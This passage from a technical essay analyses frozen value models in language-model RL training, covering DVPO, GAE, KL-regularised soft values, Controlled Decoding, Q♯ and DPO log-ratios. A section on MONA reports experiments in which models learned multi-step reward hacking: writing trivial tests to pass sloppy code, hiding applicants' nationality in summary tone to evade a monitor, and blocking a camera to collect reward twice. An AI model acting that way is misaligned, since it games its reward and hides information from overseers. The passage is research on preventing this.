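- no further true rewards become available to update either model.

The proof also requires that the data cover the possible states and tokens well enough to compute Q^π from the reward model, and that the policy stay within the range of the data. Both updates must average over the current policy's own answers and subtract the same baseline b(s). The two policy gradients then differ by at most κ(ε_R, ε_Q), which goes to zero as the errors ε_R and ε_Q do.

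The proof converts each model into the other. Given the reward model, one solves for the action values of the current policy. Given the value model, one recovers a reward by subtracting the expected value of the next token:

r̃(s, a) = Q_ψ(s, a) − γ · E[Q_ψ(s′, a′)], where the current policy chooses a′.

Both sets of action values are then close to Q^π, so the advantages are close, and so are the gradients.

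All of this is correct if the second assumption holds, but the policy π in that assumption is the one being trained, so it changes with every update. Values computed from the reward model change with the policy, while the frozen network's values stay fixed. If the policy in the example has learned to write 0 after A with probability p, the true value of A is p, but the frozen model still returns 0.5.

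| p | True Q(A) − Q(B) | Frozen Q(A) − Q(B) | Error in the frozen Q(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

At p = 0.5 the value model is exact and the two gradients agree. Once p passes 0.6, they point in opposite directions. The lemma still holds, because its bound grows with ε_Q, but ε_Q is by then as much as 0.5 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

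Training on the frozen values therefore leads the policy to settle on B, which scores 0.6, when A0 would have scored 1. The policy does learn to write 0 after A, since the frozen model assigns that token a value of 1 and the alternative a value of 0. But it also learns to begin with B, because the model assigns 0.6 to B and 0.5 to A. The loss of 0.4 isn't due to fitting error, since the value model is exact for the policy that generated its training data.

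The conversion from values to rewards fails in the same way. If the coin-tossing policy chooses a′, the recovered reward for A is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the reward for writing 0 next is 1, so A0 gets its true total of 1. If the improved policy chooses a′, as in the proof, the reward for A is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the total for A0 falls to 0.5, while B0 still gets 0.6. The recovered reward function therefore gives the wrong answer a higher total, unless a′ is chosen by the policy the values belong to.

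The claim about information is right in the sense that the frozen model's outputs at the last token contain all four scores, which a trainer could read off and use for ordinary reinforcement learning. DVPO has access to these scores but doesn't use them when it updates the first token.

The size of ε_Q, even at the start, has to be measured. A 7-billion-parameter value model assigned a higher average value to the better answer in 65 per cent of held-out pairs after training on reward-model scores, and in 68 per cent after training on preference labels. These figures measure ranking rather than the error in Q directly, but they are far from the limit in which the lemma's two gradients coincide.

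### One step of policy improvement

DVPO is a form of policy improvement, which uses the action values of an old policy, here μ, to produce a new policy that prefers the actions with the highest values. If the new policy picks only tokens whose advantage under μ is zero or positive, the performance difference lemma guarantees that it scores at least as well as μ. In the example, the new policy scores 0.6 and μ scores 0.55.

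A second round would measure the values again under the improved policy. That policy writes 0 after A, so A is now worth 1, and the next policy picks A. If the values are exact at every partial answer, each round gets at least one more token right, counting back from the end, so answers of T tokens need at most T rounds. DVPO makes many gradient updates, but they all belong to one round because the values never change.

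The guarantee also compares the trained policy with μ, not with the policy from which training starts. Suppose the starting policy chooses its first token by coin toss but already writes 0 after A nine times in ten. It scores 0.75. Training it on the frozen values of μ, the coin-tosser, moves it to B, and its score drops to 0.6. This matters in practice because Huang and colleagues train their value model on answers from several policies.

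The values also depend on the mixture of writers in the dataset. Suppose half the answers come from an expert who always writes A0, and half from the coin-tosser. Two thirds of the answers that begin with A are then the expert's, so a value model that can't distinguish between the writers assigns A a value of 0.83. That value partly reflects the expert's skill at finishing, which helps the policy in training if it can learn to write 0 next, and misleads it if it can't.

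*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) provides the best case for stopping after one round. It compares three algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying anything out, on D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots. The one-step algorithm estimates Q for the behaviour policy and improves on that policy once, with a penalty for moving away from the data. The multi-step version estimates Q again after each improvement, and the iterative version alternates single gradient steps of estimation and improvement. On data from a moderately good policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the one-step algorithm scored 83, the multi-step version 53 and the iterative version 54.

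They argue that evaluating a new policy from old data goes wrong in two ways. First, relevant data become scarcer as the policy moves away from the behaviour policy. Second, each improvement step favours actions whose values happen to be overestimated, and the next evaluation, on the same data, spreads the error to other states. Taking only one step avoids both problems, but it misses real gains when the behaviour policy is poor and the data are broad. On random data for HalfCheetah, a running robot, one step scored 7, several steps 14 and the iterative version 16.

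Only part of this carries over to language models. A trainer who has a reward model can let the new policy finish its own answers and score them, so there's no need to evaluate it from old data. But the reward model has errors too, and a policy that optimises it for longer will find more of them. Taking only one step of improvement may therefore restrain the policy. However, it blocks A0 whether the score of 1 is genuine or a mistake. A KL penalty or an earlier stop would restrain the policy without distorting the value of its first token.

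Splitting the improvement into smaller steps doesn't remove the limit. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) tried a chain of small steps in which each new policy stays close to the one before it and only the first stays close to the data. On D4RL, with a medium-sized total step, a chain of four averaged 80, compared with 42 for one large step. But the critic kept learning during those runs, and the chain's first policy helped set the critic's targets, so the chain also changed the critic. In their other experiments, which are closer to DVPO, the policy had no influence on the critic's training. Longer chains helped on one Hopper dataset, but on expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah they collapsed under settings where a single step did well.

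For a language model with a KL penalty, we can calculate the effect of a chain exactly. A penalised step of size h multiplies each token's probability by exp(h · Q) and rescales. K such steps against the same Q multiply it by exp(K · h · Q), just as one step of size K · h would. In the example, every extra step moves the policy further towards B.

Some work on language models explicitly uses one-step improvement. *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that samples several possible next steps of a solution from the reference policy. A critic pretrained on the same policy estimates each step's value, and the step's advantage is that value minus the average over the samples. The policy then trains on these stored advantages. A later version, *DAPO*, presents training the policy and critic separately as a way to make the critic accurate and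 training stable. The frozen critic in the example is exact for the reference policy, so inaccuracy is not the problem there. But because the method's description specifies which policy's values are used, a developer knows what to re-estimate before a second round.

### Can the value model follow the policy?

Huang and colleagues answer the objection that the values go out of date by arguing that in open-ended tasks the return depends little on the policy. This can be true, as in the B half of the example, where nothing after B affects the score. It depends on how much the value of a partial answer changes during training compared with the gaps between the values of the available tokens. For A the change is 0.5 and the gap is 0.1. The claim should hold better for a chat answer whose quality is settled by its general approach than for a proof or a program, where training teaches the policy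 to complete answers it used to get wrong. DVPO's tests are on chat benchmarks, where it roughly matched PPO.

A developer can test whether the frozen values still work late in training on a given task. The developer takes partial answers from a late checkpoint, adds two or three candidate next tokens to each, and has both the starting policy and the checkpoint finish them several times. If the reward model's average scores rank the candidates the same way for both, the frozen values are still good enough to choose between them.

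The other defence is τ. If τ contains fresh samples of the current policy's writing, the network could in principle detect that the policy has changed and raise its value for A. With perfect tracking, Q(A) would equal p throughout training, the lemma's second assumption would keep holding, and DVPO would behave like PPO with an exact critic. Fresh samples would also take little extra computation, since PPO generates answers anyway. But the network would have to infer the policy's habits from unrelated answers, and it would often have to evaluate a policy better than any in its training data, because the purpose of training is to produce such a policy.

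DVPO probably does not work this way in practice. Huang and colleagues describe each training instance as a prompt, a response and a score, with no separate sample of the policy's behaviour. They give no schedule for refreshing τ as the policy changes, and they call the model policy-agnostic. If it is, it has no use for τ, and its values are those of the mixture of policies behind its data. The two defences also conflict, since tracking the policy is only useful if the values depend on the policy. Anyone who adopts the method should check what their code passes in as τ and when that input last changed.

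A KL penalty slows the drift, because a policy close to the reference has values close to the reference's. Huang and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.05 by default. The strength of this penalty depends on the scale of the scores, and it is weak at the example's scale. If the trainer penalises each token separately and doesn't normalise Q, the policy still writes 0 after A almost every time and begins with B 88 per cent of the time.

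### Keeping the reward model and freezing only the baseline

The same frozen network is much safer if the reward model stays and the network only supplies the baseline. The credit for a token that follows the partial answer s is then r(x, y) − V(s). Because V(s) doesn't depend on which token the policy picks next, errors in V(s) don't change the average update.

At one point in training, the policy always writes 0 after A but still chooses A or B as its first token with equal probability. Its current expected score is 0.8, and the frozen value of the prompt is 0.55. The table shows how much each sampled answer pushes the log-odds of A. This push is the credit times 0.5 if the answer starts with A, and the credit times −0.5 if it starts with B.

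| Credit for the first token | Push if the sample is A | Push if the sample is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus current value (0.8) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score minus frozen value (0.55) | 0.225 | −0.025 | 0.1 |
| Frozen Q minus frozen value | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

The stale baseline makes the update noisier without changing its average. Using the frozen Q as the advantage removes the noise but reverses the update's direction. A smooth training curve is therefore weak evidence that the swap preserved the objective.

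The guarantee can fail in two ways. First, it applies to the plain policy gradient, whereas PPO makes several updates on each batch and clips them according to the sign of the advantage. With the stale baseline, both credits in the example are positive, so PPO clips B at a different point than it would with a current baseline. Second, the code must subtract the value before the token. If an indexing error makes it subtract the value after the token, the baseline depends on the token being credited. Suppose the policy writes 0 after A 55 per cent of the time. A then gets an average credit of 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05 and B gets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the update favours A although B is still worth more.

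The baseline is also a safer place to try a value model that generalises across policies, because errors there only add noise. *V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues) proposes a model that estimates any policy's expected performance from the prompt alone, so the baseline doesn't need repeated retraining. If such a model misjudges an unfamiliar policy, training takes longer but the optimum stays the same.

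### Generalised advantage estimation

Most PPO implementations use something between a pure baseline and a pure value-based advantage. The standard reference is *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). The estimator starts from one-step errors,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

and adds up the present one and all later ones with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

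The value after the final token is set to zero. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and the sum of temporal-difference errors is the final score minus V(s_t), so the frozen model acts only as a baseline. With λ = 0, only the first error remains, which for a frozen V is the behaviour policy's advantage.

Suppose the policy in the example always follows A with 0. The errors are the same value differences as in the shaping example, −0.05 for A and 0.5 for the 0 after it, so A's advantage is −0.05 + 0.5λ. B's advantage is 0.05 at any λ, so A has the larger advantage only if λ exceeds 0.2.

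That threshold is low only because the 0 that earns the reward comes one token after A. If it comes k tokens after A instead, and the frozen value stays at 0.5 in between, the advantage of A becomes −0.05 + 0.5λᵏ, and A is preferred only if λᵏ exceeds 0.2.

| λ | Longest delay at which A still wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 tokens |
| 0.9 | 15 tokens |
| 0.95 | 31 tokens |
| 0.99 | 160 tokens |
| 1 | no limit |

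A common λ setting such as 0.95 would therefore train the policy away from the better opening in any answer where the improvement shows up more than 31 tokens later. The same setting does less harm with an ordinary critic, because V(A) rises as the policy improves. If a developer freezes the critic in an existing PPO setup and changes nothing else, the setting biases training against anything the policy has learned to do late in its answers. Setting λ to 1 removes this bias but adds noise.

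### When a change of optimum is the aim

So far the drop from A0 to B has counted as a loss. But if A0 is a bad answer that fools the reward model, and fooling it takes both tokens, the developer wants a training method that never learns to write A in order to write 0 later.

This is the idea behind MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed for agents that act over several steps. A step here is a whole action, such as one turn of dialogue or one piece of code, after which the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with

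r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The foresight comes from the overseer, and the optimisation looks no further than the present step. Farquhar and colleagues prove, with a diagram of which quantities influence which, that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win approval for its present action, by honest means or otherwise.

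The MONA paper tested its method in three settings designed to encourage multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent must combine at least two actions to get an undeserved reward. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards but differed in how far back the trainer passed those rewards to earlier actions.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their validity and correctness but not their thoroughness. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then sloppy code that passed them. It earned a high measured reward but did poorly on proper held-out tests. The MONA model did better on the held-out tests despite a lower measured reward.

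Another model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, for instance by describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. This model's accuracy fell sharply when the experimenters swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else. The swap did not affect the MONA model, whose accuracy was about the best possible without nationality.

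The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent with a long enough planning horizon blocks the camera with one box and then collects the reward twice. The MONA agent doesn't do this.

One further experiment suggests that a frozen value model used as the advantage does not give the same protection. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision. The summarising model soon learned to pass on the nationality in a form that the monitor missed but that swayed the frozen model, and the hacking returned. A value model trained on final scores estimates this kind of result, since it predicts the score the behaviour policy would have gone on to get. In the example, if the behaviour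 policy already wrote 0 after A more than 60 per cent of the time, the frozen value of A would exceed 0.6, and one-step training would lead to the trick.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues want approval to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, rather than on what happens when someone carries it out. In the safest of the methods they describe, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task and approves only actions that would help them do so. It is much less safe to run the rest of the task with the overseer's policy or the agent's own and reward the outcome. The least safe method computes approval from the agent's real results, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Freezing a value model stops it from learning to reward the agent's newest tricks, but it still rewards any it learned from its training data.

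Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA will miss good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step, so in the programming task the model could still have written code that hard-codes the expected outputs. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, but a single token is too small for most overseers to judge. If the step is a whole answer and the task ends there, MONA no longer restricts the agent. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct.

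How well a learned approval signal would work is largely unknown. In the published results that Heath (2026) builds on in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, an ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA with a perfect overseer never hacked it and completed the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two trained classifiers, one for intended behaviour and one for hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward. The best agent trained on this signal also never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work, and because it rarely completed the task, it had little chance to discover the hack.

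## Matching the value model to the KL penalty

Values of the behaviour policy go out of date because training changes the policy that finishes the answers. The soft value, which is the best achievable score after the KL penalty, depends instead on the reward model, the reference policy and β. These usually don't change during training, so a frozen model of the soft value stays valid for the whole run if it matches the run's β and reference policy.

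### The optimal policy, token by token

We can calculate soft values backwards from the end of an answer. The soft value V of a finished answer is its score. For a partial answer s, let Q(s, a) be the soft value after adding the token a. If we know Q for every possible next token, the best distribution over next tokens maximises

E_π[Q(s, a)] − β · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)).

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, rewrites this kind of objective so that the answer is easy to see. Let Z(s) be the reference policy's average of exp(Q(s, a)/β). The objective equals

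β · log Z(s) − β · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s)), where π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique optimum. The soft value of s is therefore the first term, V(s) = β · log Z(s). The same step then gives the values one token earlier, and so on back to the prompt.

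In the running example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes 0 almost every time after A. That scores 1, minus a KL penalty of 0.1 × log 2, or 0.069, for departing from the coin toss, so the soft value of A is 0.931. After B, departing from the coin toss gains nothing, so the soft value of B is 0.6. At the prompt, the weights are exp(9.31) for A and exp(6) for B, so A gets probability 0.965.

The rewritten objective also shows that, over whole answers, a policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) treats this as a standard fact, and *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version with discounting.

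Potential-based shaping does not change π*. It lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every token a, so the factor exp(−Φ(s)/β) appears in both the weight of each token and Z(s), and cancels.

Rescaling the reward changes π*, because multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Doubling the scores at β = 0.1 raises the probability of A from 0.965 to 0.9993. A developer who normalises the reward model's scores after training the value model therefore changes the effective β, which no longer matches the one used to train the value model.

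### A closed form

Since V(s) = β · log Z(s), the quantity exp(V(s)/β) is the reference policy's average of exp(V(next)/β). That quantity is in turn an average over the token after it. Following the averages to the end of the answer gives

V(s) = β · log E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β) | s],

where the reference policy writes the rest of y. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, build their method on this formula, which they credit to several earlier papers. It holds because the next partial answer is certain once the policy has picked a token. With random transitions it can fail.

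Soft values are defined in terms of the best possible policy, which isn't available before training. The formula makes them much easier to learn because it requires only scored samples from the reference policy, which exists before training starts. A trainer can therefore fit soft values by ordinary supervised learning with a fixed target.

It also gives the difference between the soft value and the ordinary value under the reference policy. When the scores of the possible continuations lie close together compared with β, the soft value is approximately

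mean score + variance of the score / (2β).

In the example, the score after A has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. At β = 1, the approximation gives a soft value of 0.625, and the exact soft value is 0.620. The score after B has no variance, so its approximate and exact soft values both equal its mean. When a partial answer's outcome is uncertain, the soft value is higher than the mean score because the policy can learn to pick the good continuations. This difference grows as β falls.

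### A value model for the wrong β

The table shows the probability of starting with A under three choices of value. The reference policy is also the behaviour policy here, so its ordinary values are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B.

| β in the run | Soft value of A | P(A), matching soft values | P(A), soft values for β = 1 | P(A), ordinary values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
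| 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.558 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.49 |

The preferred first token changes from A to B near β = 1.2, where the soft value of A falls below 0.6. Above that β, the KL penalty for reliably writing 0 after A exceeds the gain in score, so B is the better first token. The ordinary values rank B above A regardless of β, which is correct only when the penalty is heavy.

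At β = 0.1, the policy built on ordinary values has an expected score of 0.71, well below the optimal policy's 0.99. After subtracting the KL penalty, the totals are 0.678 and 0.865. The gap of 0.187 is β times the divergence between the two policies, which is 1.87. The policy built on ordinary values stays closer to the reference, with a divergence of 0.30 compared with 1.21, but its score is low even for that divergence. The optimal policy for β = 0.38 also has a divergence of 0.30, and its expected score is 0.80.

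Soft values for β = 1 do better at β = 0.1 because they rank A above B, but they give A a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.965. The resulting policy isn't optimal for either penalty, since the values are computed for a weakly trained continuation after A, while the weights push strongly towards the higher-valued option. If the developer had prepared the value model for β = 2, lowering β would have moved the policy towards B.

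### Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling

Two methods from 2024 steer a frozen language model by weighting its next-token probabilities with exp(Q/β), where Q is the reference policy's ordinary value.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) prove in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that this weighting is optimal for a token-by-token objective. The objective penalizes divergence only at the next token and assumes that the reference policy writes everything after it. The theorem is correct, and Mudgal and colleagues say that their objective is more restrictive than the one in standard RLHF. In the example, the objective does not account for steering at the second token.

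*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim. Its Proposition 3.1 presents the same weighting as the solution to the usual problem of maximising the expected score within a limit on the divergence from the reference model. The running example contradicts this, because 0.71 is not the best expected score available at a divergence of 0.30. Zhou and colleagues make the same objection to both methods.

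Zhou and colleagues illustrate the objection with their own two-branch tree. The left branch always scores 0.1. In the right branch, the reference policy finds a continuation worth 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise scores 0, so the branch averages 0.05. As β approaches zero, Controlled Decoding always goes left and earns 0.1, while the policy with soft values goes right and earns 1. At β = 0.1, the soft value of the right branch is 0.70. When β is above about 0.73, going left is correct.

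They also prove that Controlled Decoding can end up further from the reference model on this tree. They give its divergence in the limit as log(1/p_L) and the soft policy's as log(1/p_R), where p_L and p_R are the reference's probabilities of going left and right. The second figure counts only the first choice, but the soft policy must also take a one-in-twenty continuation every time, which adds log 20, or about 3. Controlled Decoding therefore has the larger divergence only if p_L is less than a twentieth of p_R.

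Ordinary values can still work well. In Han and colleagues' tests on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, their method beat PPO in 60 per cent of comparisons on average and roughly matched picking the highest-reward sample out of 128. They assume that the language model needs only a small change, which corresponds to a large β relative to the spread of scores. The soft value is then only slightly higher than the ordinary value.

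### Q♯ on mathematics and graphs

Q♯ trains a model to predict the final score under the reference policy and converts the prediction to a soft value. For each training example, the current steered model writes an answer up to a random point, and the reference policy finishes it. The scores therefore come from the reference policy's continuations, as the closed form requires, but the partial answers are ones the steered model reaches. Repeating the process makes the predictions more accurate without changing their target.

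Zhou and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter value model, β = 0.1 and two rounds of data collection to steer 8-billion-parameter Llama models. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer, with the divergence from the reference model in brackets.

| Benchmark and reference model | Reference | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ |
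|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% (6.39) | 78.4% (2.65) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% (7.43) | 85.1% (3.67) |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% (15.27) | 27.1% (7.14) |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% (26.8) | 46.7% (8.69) |

Q♯ is only 0.6 to 2.2 points more accurate than Controlled Decoding, but it has less than half the divergence on most rows. The gaps are similar when each model answers eight times and takes a majority vote. The 1-billion-parameter value model raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent, and a 3-billion-parameter one raised it to 64.1.

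Every answer here scores 0 or 1, which makes the small gap in accuracy less surprising. If p is the reference policy's chance of success after a token, Controlled Decoding weights the token by exp(p/β) and Q♯ weights it by 1 − p + p · exp(1/β). Both weights rise with p, so both methods give the largest weight to the same token. The reversal in the two trees requires a third possible score, such as 0.6 or 0.1.

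At β = 0.1, improving the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.95 multiplies a token's odds by 1.65 under Controlled Decoding and by 1.06 under Q♯. Improving it from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies them by 1.5 under Controlled Decoding and by 5 under Q♯. Controlled Decoding thus diverges from the reference policy on choices that hardly matter, at points where the model was already likely to succeed. As β approaches zero, the exact soft policy tends to the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. Its divergence can't exceed log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's chance of success, so the limit is 0.69 for a problem that the reference solves half the time. Controlled Decoding has no such limit. This probably explains why its divergence rose steeply on GSM8K as Zhou and colleagues lowered β, until accuracy fell below that of the unsteered model.

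Some of the accuracy gap may have other causes. Controlled Decoding, as Mudgal and colleagues describe it, uses a squared-error loss and one fixed dataset. Zhou and colleagues tested parts of Q♯ separately on validation problems. Predicting the distribution instead of using squared error added 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, and the second round of data added about one point on each. These effects are as large as the gaps in the table.

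On another task, soft values made no visible difference. In a star graph, several paths of equal length lead out from a central node, and the language model must write the path to a given goal. Ordinary pretraining teaches the model to pick the first node at random and follow that path to its end, a shortcut that is right one time in five when there are five paths. Zhou and colleagues found that Q♯ came close to perfect accuracy and that Controlled Decoding did about as well, while REINFORCE and RPO, which update the model's weights, never beat the shortcut. Once the first node is chosen, the score has almost no variance, so ordinary and soft values are nearly equal.

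### One model for many values of β

The closed form computes the soft value from the distribution of final scores, and β enters only in that calculation. A network that predicts the whole distribution therefore works for any β. In the example, it would predict that A leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability and that B always leads to 0.6. A network trained to output the soft value at β = 1 would give 0.620 for A, and the soft value at β = 0.1 can't be computed from that number alone.

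When the score is always 0 or 1, its average determines its whole distribution. An ordinary value model trained on the reference policy's answers is therefore enough, as long as the developer converts its output p to β · log(1 − p + p · exp(1/β)) before using it as a weight or an advantage. For graded scores, Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing the range into bins and predicting the probability of each bin.

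The soft value is harder for the network to learn when β is small. Suppose a partial answer leads to success once in a thousand attempts. Its soft value at β = 0.1 is 0.31, but a few hundred training attempts may include no successes, in which case the network would estimate a value of about zero. The guarantee that Zhou and colleagues prove for Q♯ also weakens when exp(r/β) varies more under the reference policy.

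A small β also amplifies errors in the value model. An error of ε in a soft value multiplies a token's odds by exp(ε/β), so an error of 0.01 changes the odds by about 10 per cent at β = 0.1 and by a factor of 22,000 at β = 0.001. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) settled on β = 0.001 for a countdown task, in which the model does arithmetic with given numbers. At that setting, a learned value model's errors would mostly determine which tokens are chosen.

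Replacing the distribution with an average loses the soft value again. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate soft values from preferences alone. For each continuation, the method converts the probability that people prefer it to a fixed comparison answer into a score difference, then puts the differences into the closed form. The practical version averages the preference probabilities before converting them. In the example, with B0 as the comparison answer, people prefer A0 to it 60 per cent of the time and A1 35 per cent of the time. The average, 48 per cent, converts to a value of 0.506 for A whatever β is. At β = 0.1, A gets a probability of 0.28, nearly the same as with ordinary values. In the paper's experiments, the method still performed about as well as Q♯ with a known reward, and better than Q♯ with a reward model fitted to the same preferences.

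Another approach retrains the value model on the answers it helped to produce. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) do this for two rounds, and their results beat the base model's in 77.5 per cent of dialogue comparisons judged by GPT-4. They attribute the improvement to better coverage of good answers. Retraining also changes what the value model estimates, because the steered model now finishes the answers. At β = 0.1, the second round would give A a value of almost 1 and a probability of 0.982. That corrects nearly all of the error in the ordinary values but overshoots the correct 0.965, because the recorded scores leave out the KL penalty of 0.069 that the policy incurs by writing 0 reliably.

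### Training a policy on frozen soft values

Matching β matters only for some uses of a frozen value model. When the model supplies summed value differences or a baseline, soft values computed for the wrong β do no more harm than any other error in the values of partial answers.

Matching the value model to the KL penalty matters when the frozen values are used directly to choose between tokens, either as weights on the reference policy or as PPO advantages. With PPO advantages, soft values solve the problem that DVPO has with ordinary values. If each token's credit is its frozen soft Q and the trainer penalizes only that token's divergence, the optimum at every partial answer is π*, and it remains π* as the policy improves. The penalty must exclude later tokens because Q already includes their penalties. In the example, counting those penalties twice lowers the probability of A from 0.965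 to 0.93.

DVPO divides Q by its standard deviation over the batch, which would undo the match. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the division multiplies the values by five, so a nominal β of 0.5 is effectively 0.1. The standard deviation also varies between batches, so no fixed soft value would match every batch.

With exact soft values, the formula already gives every next-token probability, so policy training doesn't need to discover them. Training still removes the extra computation that steering requires, which Han and colleagues reduce by scoring only the most likely next tokens and giving the rest the average value.

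Two recent methods use the same formulas without a frozen value model. Brown and colleagues write Q as V(s) + β · log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), with the policy and V as two outputs of one network, so any improvement in Q also improves the policy. They train Q by squared error on fresh answers. Their method matched PPO on the penalised objective in summarisation and dialogue, and a language model acting as judge preferred its answers. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, use no critic. They argue that a separately trained critic gives biased soft advantages because it doesn't track the current policy, so they treat the whole answer as one action and estimate its advantage from other samples for the same prompt. The bias they describe concerns the soft values of the current policy, which change during training, while those of the optimal policy stay fixed.

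### DPO's log-ratio is a soft advantage

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces each answer's score in the Bradley-Terry loss with β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The original derivation treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov and colleagues show what the ratio means for individual tokens.

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* gives

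β · log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = V(next) − V(s).

The left side is the log-ratio, which anyone with the two models can calculate. The right side is the soft advantage of the token. If V at a finished answer equals that answer's score, the log-ratio is also the kind of value difference that can replace a reward model. Here are the log-ratios for the optimal policy in the example at β = 0.1, where the soft value of the prompt is 0.865.

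| Answer | First token | Second token | Total | Score minus 0.865 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| A1 | 0.066 | −0.931 | −0.865 | −0.865 |
| B0 or B1 | −0.265 | 0 | −0.265 | −0.265 |

The first token A now has a positive credit, whereas its ordinary advantage under the coin-tosser was −0.05. Each total equals the score minus a constant for the prompt, which cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so DPO doesn't need to compute it. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can represent every per-token reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a shaping term. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same form, a scaled log-ratio plus terms that depend only on the partial answers.

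The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to total reward, and that both answers in a comparison start from the same prompt and run to the end, after which rewards are zero. The log-ratio equals the advantage for the true reward only if training also reaches the optimum, with data that cover the possible answers. Zhang proves a similar recovery result for his own loss and stresses that it describes an exact fit, not what a trained network does.

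Do and colleagues prove that a policy's log-ratios match the soft advantages for a given reward only if the policy is optimal for that reward. This is compatible with Rafailov and colleagues' statement that a language model is always optimal for some reward, because any policy's log-ratios are exact soft advantages for the reward defined by their totals over finished answers. A half-trained DPO model's log-ratios are therefore exact soft advantages for a slightly wrong reward, and a developer should check the model's scores on finished answers before using it to supply rewards.

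The evidence that DPO assigns credit sensibly to tokens is suggestive. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts, then planted errors in a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The log-ratios changed mainly at the planted errors. This is one example, and their appendix has a few more. In a second test, they searched for the DPO model's most probable answers, which in theory amounts to searching with the soft values. Keeping five candidates at a time raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent. Keeping more made the answers much longer and worse, which they took as a sign of over-optimising the learned reward.

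### Changing the reference policy

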